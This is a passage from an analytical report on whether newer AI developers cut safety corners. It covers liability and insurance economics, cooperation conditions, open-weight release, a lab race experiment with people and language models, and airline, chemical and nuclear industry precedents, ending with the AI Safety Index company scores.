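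Compulsory insurance could make a poor company pay, through its premiums, for harm that it couldn't otherwise cover. The company wouldn't usually buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for damages that it would never have had to bear. In Shavell's example, that share is seven-tenths for a person with $30,000. Compulsory cover works well if insurers can see how careful each company is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, an insured company has no financial reason to take care. Insurers would have trouble judging how careful AI developers are, given that Anthropic finds its own biology results ambiguous. A minimum-assets rule avoids that difficulty, but Shavell (2005) notes that it disadvantages people whose assets fall below the minimum. It might bar a chemical plant that could cover its expected harm of $100,000 but not the millions that a rare disaster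 would cost.

Poorer firms aren't always more careless. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, shows that risk-averse people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause sometimes spend more on care than others who could. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may fear losing it more than a simple expected-value calculation implies.

Large companies can be judgment-proof as well. If the incident in the invented example did $5 trillion of harm, the established company could lose only $50 billion, or 1 percent of the harm, and the entrant only 0.02 percent. The established company would still run the $50 million tests, but it would refuse a $1 billion precaution that prevented $50 billion of expected harm. So liability gives leaders a stronger incentive than challengers to avoid ordinary accidents, but it gives both far too little incentive to prevent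 the worst catastrophes.

### A reputation that the whole industry shares

So far, the company at fault has lost its own customers. Klein and Leffler observe that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses future sales. AI products carry brand names, but a frightened public or legislature may still blame AI in general.

Suppose an incident costs the industry $100 billion in lost business, and each developer bears this in proportion to its sales. An entrant with 1 percent of sales loses $1 billion. If skipping tests again saves the entrant $50 million and raises the chance of the incident by 1 percentage point, the entrant's expected loss is $10 million. The other developers face an expected loss of $990 million from a decision they didn't make. They would gain by paying for the entrant's tests, if they could agree on how to divide the cost.

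A shared reputation also weakens the reward for being careful. If customers think all well-known models are about equally safe, an entrant can benefit from the leaders' testing without doing its own, and a more careful entrant gets little credit.

### When buyers pay for safer models

AI developers often sell to other companies, which build the model into their own products and may take the blame when it fails. Tsoy (2026) models this supply chain in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same AI model in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

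The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Each agency's cost per unit of sales is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how costly poor safety training is, k is the agency's own safety data and n is the developer's. The number ρ is between 0 and 1 because general safety data is less useful to an agency than data about its own work, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

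In the main version of Tsoy's model, the developer bears no accident costs but may still invest in safety, because a safer AI model saves the agencies money and the developer captures part of the saving through a higher fee. The agencies keep the rest, so the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower costs takes business from its rivals.

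The developer's investment benefits all its buyers at once, so it invests more when it has more buyers. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the developer has half of the bargaining power, buyers pay a subscription, and safety data costs everyone the same. As long as the buyers do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formula reduces to n = (m/4)², where m is the number of buyers and n is 1 for a model with no extra training. With 20 buyers n is 25, and with 10 it is 6.25. This suggests that a challenger with few business customers would spend less on safety, but the formula describes a lone developer in markets of different sizes, not two rivals in the same market.

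The main model also assumes that all buyers have the same costs and the same losses from poor safety. That leaves out the difference between a bank that could lose a lot of money over one bad answer and a tiny app maker that could close and start again. A challenger that sells mostly to banks would face more pressure than one that sells mostly to app makers. In an appendix, Tsoy lets buyers' costs differ, and each buyer then chooses its own level of safety spending. But accident costs still rise in proportion to sales, and no buyer escapes them by going bankrupt.

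Another appendix considers rival developers. If buyers can't easily switch between them, competition lowers the developers' fees but leaves their safety investment unchanged. If switching is easy, price competition eliminates their profit and drives them from the market. Tsoy also finds that dividing existing liability between the developer and its buyers changes only the fee, because the developer passes its share on. That result holds only if the developer can pay, and a small firm may not be able to.

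Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risk. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent refund rules, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help with pathogens, unless it expects a scandal to damage its reputation.

### Conditions for cooperation, applied to a challenger

Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, asked what would lead developers to keep to responsible practices when each could gain by cutting them. They identified five conditions:

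- **High trust:** a developer expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** it gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by defecting while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** it does badly if everyone defects.

With two developers, let p be the probability that the other one cooperates. Cooperation is the better choice if

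pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is the payoff if both cooperate, b if only this developer does, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. Suppose a leader's payoffs are a = 10, b = 4, c = 8 and d = 5. It should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in three. Now suppose a challenger loses more by being careful alone (b = 2) and gains more by being careless alone (c = 9). It needs a chance above three in four. These payoffs are invented, but they show how a challenger could reasonably refuse a deal that a leader accepts.

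A challenger is likely to have high exposure, because delay hurts it more than it hurts a leader. Its advantage from defecting may be large if saving a few months would bring it level with the leaders, and liability will offset little of that gain if the challenger has few assets. It may also have a small share in the upside, since public trust in AI is worth most to the companies with the most sales. The downside is harder to judge, because a collapse of the AI market would cost an entrant less than a leader, but a catastrophe that killed its staff and owners would be just as bad for either.

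A challenger that sees the leaders loosen their own policies has less reason to trust them to cooperate. Repeated dealings make restraint easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they matter less to a start-up that may not survive.

The main counterargument is that entering late has benefits. Askell and colleagues mention that a later entrant can use the leader's research, learn from the leader's market experience and wait for clearer regulation. If arriving second is nearly as profitable as arriving first, the challenger gains little from rushing and has less reason to cut tests. The five conditions come from an analysis of more pessimistic cases, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

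### How releasing the weights weakens these pressures

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse and close an account. If it releases the weights, it can't see what people do with their own copies. The developer and the customers who are supposed to punish it may therefore never learn that its model helped with an attack.

People who download a model for free also have no subscription to cancel. The developer may still have hosting customers to lose, but those customers can run the same weights elsewhere. Someone who wants the model for an attack won't care about the developer's reputation.

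Liability is weaker for open-weight developers because harm is hard to trace to their models. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who can't pay from injurers whom nobody sues, and call the second case the disappearing defendant problem. An open-weight developer may be easy to find, but victims have to show that the attacker used its model, perhaps in a version that someone else had retrained. A court may instead hold the person who retrained or misused the model responsible.

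Difficulty tracing incidents to a model can change the behavior of a rich company as well as a poor one. In the invented example, the established company expects to lose $500 million by skipping the tests. If outsiders could trace only one such incident in twenty to its model, the expected loss would fall to $25 million, and it would skip them too. More assets, a richer parent or a larger insurance policy wouldn't make incidents easier to trace, so Meta's wealth is a weaker safeguard for a model it releases openly than for one it keeps on its own servers.

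Open weights also shift safety work to users. In Tsoy's appendix, businesses that adopt an open-weight model have to do any extra safety training themselves, and the total amount of training is generally lower than when a paid developer contributes. Legitimate businesses at least have a reason to do some of this training.

Releasing a model openly does expose its developer to more outside scrutiny. Askell and colleagues list open sourcing among the ways to let outsiders examine an AI system in detail. Researchers can test a downloaded model without the developer's permission and publish what they find, so a careless developer is less able to hide a weak model behind a good reputation. These findings put pressure on the developer only if somebody it depends on reads and acts on them.

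## Laboratory experiments on falling behind in a race

The models of racing and liability assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and act on it. Real people may panic, copy each other or misjudge the odds. Experimenters can test the assumption by paying volunteers to race against each other, although a volunteer playing for a few pounds is in a very different position from a company.

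### An AI race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player more in the short term. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

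The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

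The paper's payoff formulas give the average earnings, in units, of a player who always makes the same choice against a rival who does the same:

| Maximum risk | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

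When the maximum risk is 10 percent, a player earns more by always choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, a player earns more by matching the rival.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they mistook chance patterns for real effects. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also predicted that players' appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble didn't predict what they did in the race.

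Players in the 10 percent version, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But the three versions ran on different dates and attracted different people. For example, 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The difference in Unsafe choices isn't statistically significant in the regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

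### Did falling behind make people less careful?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice in the main regressions was the rival's choice in the round before. In the two most detailed regressions its coefficients are 0.64 and 0.61, so an Unsafe choice by the rival went with nearly double the odds of an Unsafe choice by the player. Someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a chance of about 65 percent after an Unsafe one. (These figures are for a player with an average lead who had just chosen Safe.)

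The evidence on race position is weaker. In one detailed regression, which controls for what players did in the first round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter after a round in which both players had chosen Safe (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). In the other, which leaves out the first round, the effect is smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

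Even the significant result covers only one situation. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe and the player Safe, the coefficients in the same regression add up to almost no effect of position. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly *more* Unsafe play. That case is common, since players chose Unsafe in more than half of the rounds. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, being ahead also went with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not significant.

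The paper's supplement reports the kind of regression that the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for position is −0.29 (p = 0.064). So even the finding that players tend to follow their rival depends partly on the statistical method.

The title therefore claims more than the experiment supports, because "Drives" implies a cause and Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their regressions show only associations. It is safer to say that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did, and may have done so more often when they were behind.

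The experiment could also have hidden a real effect of falling behind. Players start level and only Unsafe choices open a gap, so the player in front has always chosen Unsafe more often. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe six times finishes on 12 steps, and one who chooses it four times finishes on 11. Reckless people therefore tend to end up in front and cautious people behind. This makes leaders look less careful, even if falling behind makes each person more inclined to take risks.

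*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The winners won because they had chosen Unsafe more often, so the gap doesn't show that success made them careless.

Copying a rival is also hard to separate from trying to catch up. A player who chooses Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe loses half a step, and might then switch to Unsafe out of imitation, revenge or fear of losing. A player who expects to lose also has a motive created by the rules, which is to collect the higher pay for Unsafe play with little risk of a setback. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from that of past choices, and making losers bear some of the risk would remove the motive created by the rules.

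### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, whose team includes Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. To see what each language model responded to, they trained a statistical model to predict its next choice from both players' last choices, the gap in steps, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table gives the factor that contributed most to the predictions for each language model, with its share.

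| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Main predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in steps (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, which almost settled its choice |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clearly |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice (48%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice (34%) |
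| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

For people, the gap in steps contributed only 14 percent, which is another reason to doubt that falling behind was the main influence on them.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't react to its rival the way people did. The other models mostly stuck to a narrow range of behavior. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People's games covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices barely differed between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent.

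The models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to act as a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The results are poor evidence of how people or companies would behave, though they could matter if developers let such models make decisions for them.

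Only the two OpenAI models played in larger races. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are far above its 54 percent in two-player races, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and the larger races had no matching two-player version, so the higher rates may have little to do with competition.

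Without a personality in its instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. The difference was only 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano. When instructed to seek risk, GPT-5-nano instead chose Unsafe more often when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same sorting problem as in the human experiment, since a copy that had already chosen Unsafe more often was more likely to be leading.

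### What earlier tournaments found

Economists studied risk-taking in contests long before anyone applied it to AI, and their evidence that trailing contestants gamble is stronger. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had two contestants choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one starting in the lead. Risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two contestants' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. The subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

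The leader can stay ahead by copying whatever the follower does if a gamble turns out the same way for everyone who takes it, but copying doesn't protect the lead if each player's outcome is independent. Skipping a safety test probably falls somewhere between these cases, because a scandal at one AI company could also drive customers away from its rivals.

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, put Norwegian students into groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, a student received 100 units and chose how much to bet on a lottery. The student had a one-in-three chance of making a profit of 2.5 times the stake, and otherwise lost the stake. Only the student with the most units at the end won the prize of 600 kroner, about $108 at the time.

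When students saw the results after every round, those who were trailing invested 68 units on average and leaders invested 47. The difference remained after Eriksen and Kvaløy controlled for sex and for how much each student had invested in the previous round. A student's position depended partly on luck in the lottery, whereas position in the AI race depended only on past recklessness. The result was less consistent when students had to fix their investments for three rounds at a time. Trailing students then invested more than leaders in the last three rounds and less in the middle three, though the latter difference wasn't significant.

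Second place paid nothing extra in that tournament, so a student who was behind near the end had no reason to hold back. A fast follower that can profit by selling a cheaper product has more to lose from a failed gamble. Contestants may also take risks that don't improve their chances. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) suggest that people may think they have to gamble to win because they remember stories of winners who did.

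Risk-taking also depends on distance from the lead. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied professionals competing for large rewards and found that those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those further back took less. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that the most dangerous follower is the one that has nearly caught up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, measured effort rather than risk in a laboratory patent race and found that players put in the most effort when they were tied.

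### From volunteers to companies

The stakes in the AI race experiment were small: the prize of 100 units was worth £2, and a volunteer could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work. Small stakes can make people careless because they have little to lose, but they also give people less reason to try to win. Genakos and Pagliero's study of professionals at least shows that contestants just behind the leaders still take risks when the rewards are large.

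A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a company that skips a biosecurity test mostly endangers other people. Volunteers might choose Safe more often if a stranger could lose money, or less often if they kept their own earnings whatever happened. We can't tell which from this experiment, and the answer matters most for the catastrophes that safety norms are meant to prevent.

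In the experiment, one person had two minutes to choose between buttons marked SAFE and UNSAFE. At a company, a decision to skip a test may need approval from a board, lawyers and safety staff. Managers also seldom see their options labeled so plainly, and some would argue that the faster option is safe enough.

The game had no customers who preferred careful companies and no regulator who could punish unsafe choices. The only reward for choosing Safe was a lower chance of a setback. The experiment therefore did not test whether customers or regulators can keep challengers to safety norms.

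Volunteers could also see what their rival had just done and how much risk it had built up. AI developers can see that a competitor has released a model, but often not which tests it skipped. If companies react to each other as the volunteers did, secrecy would mean they react to what they suspect rivals are doing. Openness could make them more or less careful, because the volunteers were more likely to choose either Safe or Unsafe after seeing a rival make the same choice.

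## New entrants and safety in other industries

Airlines, chemical makers and nuclear operators have long had to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters. Regulators have recorded their accidents and toxic emissions for decades. These records help show whether newcomers were more dangerous than established firms, and whether voluntary standards changed what companies did.

### Airlines that entered after deregulation

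Until 1978, a federal agency decided which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. New airlines then entered the market and competed on price. But as McKenzie (1991) points out in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce safety rules. The entrants therefore show how newcomers behave under binding rules, which is an easier test than keeping voluntary promises.

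The most alarming result is in *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which found that the risk of death per flight in 1979–86 was twelve times as high on the new jet airlines as on the established trunk lines. But *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, notes that only three of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. If crashes happen at random, three crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to about three times the observed rate. Even at a fifth of the observed rate, the new airlines would be more than twice as dangerous as the trunk lines, if we treat the trunk lines' rate as exact.

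Studies that counted all accidents, including non-fatal ones, found little sign that entrants were worse. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler (1989) studied 25 entrants in 1982–85. According to McKenzie, the entrants had a higher average accident rate than the established airlines, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rose suggests this may be partly because accident rates varied so much among the 25. The entrants' FAA inspection ratings weren't significantly different either, and Kanafani and Keeler thought entrants were, if anything, spending more of their resources on maintenance. McKenzie, who quotes that finding, was arguing for further deregulation, but Rose's review reaches a similar conclusion about total accidents.

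William Evans (1989) even found that entrants had less than half the accident rate of established airlines, other things equal. He thought regulators might have been watching newly certified airlines more closely. If so, the entrants' good record is evidence for strict supervision, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

Inexperience may explain why entrants did worse on fatal accidents but not on accidents in general. A new airline can have pilots who are new to their jobs even if it spends generously on maintenance. In Rose's data, airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents, but experience had at most a weak effect on total accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn (1989) found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at the newer airlines and 0.16 at the trunk lines.

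The results also depend on who counts as an entrant. World Airlines was new to scheduled interstate flights but had flown charters before deregulation. Its two accidents in 1981–85 gave it a rate of more than 51 per million departures, about four times the next highest rate in Rose's sample. Oster (2012) concluded that the effect of entrants was hard to assess because the numbers were small, but that it wasn't large.

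The airline evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that newcomers generally cut safety. It is less reassuring about the worst newcomers, which matter most for the adoption problem Adler describes in AI. But three crashes are too few to tell whether the airlines involved were careless or unlucky.

### Thin profits and accidents

Being short of money may affect a company's safety more than being new. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

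The link between profits and accidents might exist because good managers are good at both profits and safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own average, and the link became stronger. This makes it more likely that money itself affects safety, though it doesn't prove it.

The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines and absent at the largest, but there were too few accidents to rule out chance. Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which were about 30 times as common. Incidents are hazards, such as near-collisions, that end without serious injury or major damage. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with slightly more reports, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

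Rose suggests that large airlines may have easier access to money in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. A challenger in AI could likewise have more freedom than a leader to cut safety spending when money is short. However, even Rose's small airlines were large by industry standards, because the study left out commuter carriers.

*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a BYU News article, describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Accidents were less likely when profits were far above or far below an airline's goal, and every 10 percent deviation from the goal was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. Rose's results suggest that an airline in deep financial trouble should be especially dangerous, while Madsen's suggest that the danger is greatest close to the target.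 If Madsen is right and the pattern carries over to AI, the challenger to worry about is one that could narrowly meet its launch date or revenue goal by skipping a test.

### What an unsafe airline has to lose

Airlines lose money when their planes crash. Rose's review describes a study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, who found that an airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars, on the first trading day after a fatal accident with passengers on board. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that shares fell 2.3 percent, or about $31 million, over two days after crashes that involved pilot error. They estimated that higher insurance premiums cost the airline about $10 million, which would explain a third or more of the loss.

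Passengers forget crashes quickly. In the first two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it, but after eight weeks bookings were within 10 percent of normal. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines also rarely compete openly on safety.

After a crash, regulators can hurt a company more than passengers can. McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, lost about 10 percent of its market value in the four days after a 1979 crash in Chicago. It lost another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose suspects that investors were reacting more to what the FAA might do than to the damage to the company's reputation.

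Rules also seem to have helped small commuter airlines, which had a much worse safety record than the jet airlines. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Safety was improving across the industry at the time, so the rules can't explain the whole drop, but many of the prevented accidents were of kinds the new rules addressed.

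Regulators can also miss problems at a new airline. In May 1996 a plane flown by ValuJet, a discount airline less than three years old, crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had prepared badly for shipping had started a fire in the hold. Investigators blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA's weak oversight. The FAA grounded ValuJet the following month and later supervised new carriers more closely. One crash can't settle whether entrants are more dangerous, but it shows that licensing and inspection are not enough if inspectors don't check outsourced work.

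### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a program that more closely resembles today's AI safety frameworks. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed after disasters such as the one in Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt the program, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but they could choose by how much, and using less office paper could count.

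Companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to check them. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but at the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled one for falling short.

King and Lenox used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. They asked which companies joined and whether members improved faster.

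Large and well-known companies were more likely to join. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from criticism. Only about 130 of roughly 1,500 companies belonged in 1990, but those members owned about a third of the facilities. As Jennifer Nash notes in her work on such codes, a company can benefit from a trade association's lobbying without joining.

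Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. After 1990, annual emission cuts grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

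King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public attention to companies outside it. If they are right, a voluntary norm can put pressure on firms that never adopt it, which would favor a race to the top. But joining would also have relieved the pressure on companies that had promised to do better. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or already made the easiest cuts.

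The program later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the program said it now had a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial checks and an outside threat, from regulators or campaigners, among the things that make such programs work. The emissions data stop in 1996, so we can't tell from them whether the stricter version did better.

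### Nuclear operators and the threat of a shutdown

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American nuclear operator had reason to fear that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates its members' plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who wrote the 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* about the operators, considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

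Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect, so that can't be the whole explanation. INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers could therefore lose the right to run its reactor.

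Cooperation was also easier because the industry had few companies and government regulation limited competition between them, so a careful operator had less reason to worry that a cheaper rival would take its customers. We can also learn little about newcomers from this example, since nobody could start running a reactor without a licence. King and Lenox hypothesize from the contrast with Responsible Care that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders, but two industries are too few to confirm this.

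### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few leaders, and a disaster at one could damage them all. Some outsiders, including CAISI and UK AISI, also know enough to inspect the models. But AI developers compete fiercely, and a new one doesn't need anything like a reactor licence. Giving government the power to block dangerous releases, as Amodei has called for, would bring AI closer to aviation and nuclear power in this respect.

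Voluntary AI safety frameworks look more like the early version of Responsible Care. Developers write their own thresholds and largely judge their own compliance, and their peers rarely penalize them. The chemical industry's record suggests that large, visible challengers such as Meta would be more likely to sign up than obscure start-ups, and that signing up would not by itself make them safer.

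A power to withdraw unsafe products from use would also work less well for open-weight models. The FAA could ground every DC-10 after the Chicago crash because it knew where the planes were and who flew them. Nobody can track downloaded weights that way, so a licence would have to apply before release.

The biggest difference between AI and other industries is that outsiders have fewer events to count. Researchers still disagree about how safe new airlines are after millions of flights, and an AI developer releases only a few models a year. No AI catastrophe is on record, so nobody can estimate a rate from past events, and insurers lack the kind of accident history they use to charge careless airlines more. Minor failures are a poor substitute if AI is like aviation, where new entrants looked normal on total accidents but worse on fatal ones.

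AI developers could report near misses as airlines do, for example when a model almost gives someone dangerous help. But the number of reports depends on what happens to those who make them. McKenzie describes how, from 1968 to 1971, the FAA granted immunity from penalties to people who reported near-collisions. Reports rose from 559 in 1965 to 2,230 in 1968, then fell from 1,350 in 1971 to 231 in 1972, when the immunity ended. A challenger that reports no near misses may be safe, or it may have decided that the consequences of reporting them are too severe.

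## What developers publish and promise: comparative audits

Outsiders who want to compare developers mostly have to rely on what the developers publish, because there have been no AI catastrophes and few reported near misses. Several groups now score companies on their safety frameworks, system cards and promises. The leaders score much higher than the challengers in the best-known of these audits, but it is unclear how much of the gap reflects safer practices rather than better documentation.

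### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its *AI Safety Index* twice a year. The latest edition (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The risk assessment indicators, for example, include whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it lets outsiders test a model before release.

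The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent every company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They judged each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute uses the American grading scale, in which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

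The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which appeared in December.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
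| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | – | No |

In the Summer 2026 edition, the three leaders average 2.32, about a C+, and the six challengers average 0.75, about a D−. Meta, the highest-scoring challenger, is 0.69 points below Google DeepMind, the lowest-scoring leader.

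Among the eight companies in both editions, the gap grew from about 1.3 points to about 1.5, almost entirely because the scores of challengers other than Meta fell. If competition were pushing challengers to improve, the gap should have shrunk. But the editions were only six months apart, and they aren't fully comparable because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use and one reviewer was new.

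### Country, money and the challenger's position

Nationality explains almost none of the difference, since the three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the three Western challengers (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77. DeepSeek scored little more than half as much as Z.ai and Alibaba, although all three work under the same Chinese rules. Those rules require security assessments before a public launch, but according to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks. Chinese companies therefore largely decide for themselves how to handle those risks.

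A company's wealth doesn't explain much of its score either. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and Z.ai is a far smaller AI specialist, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Meta's lead over the other challengers is consistent with rich companies being able to afford more safety work, but xAI also has ample money and its score was half of Meta's.

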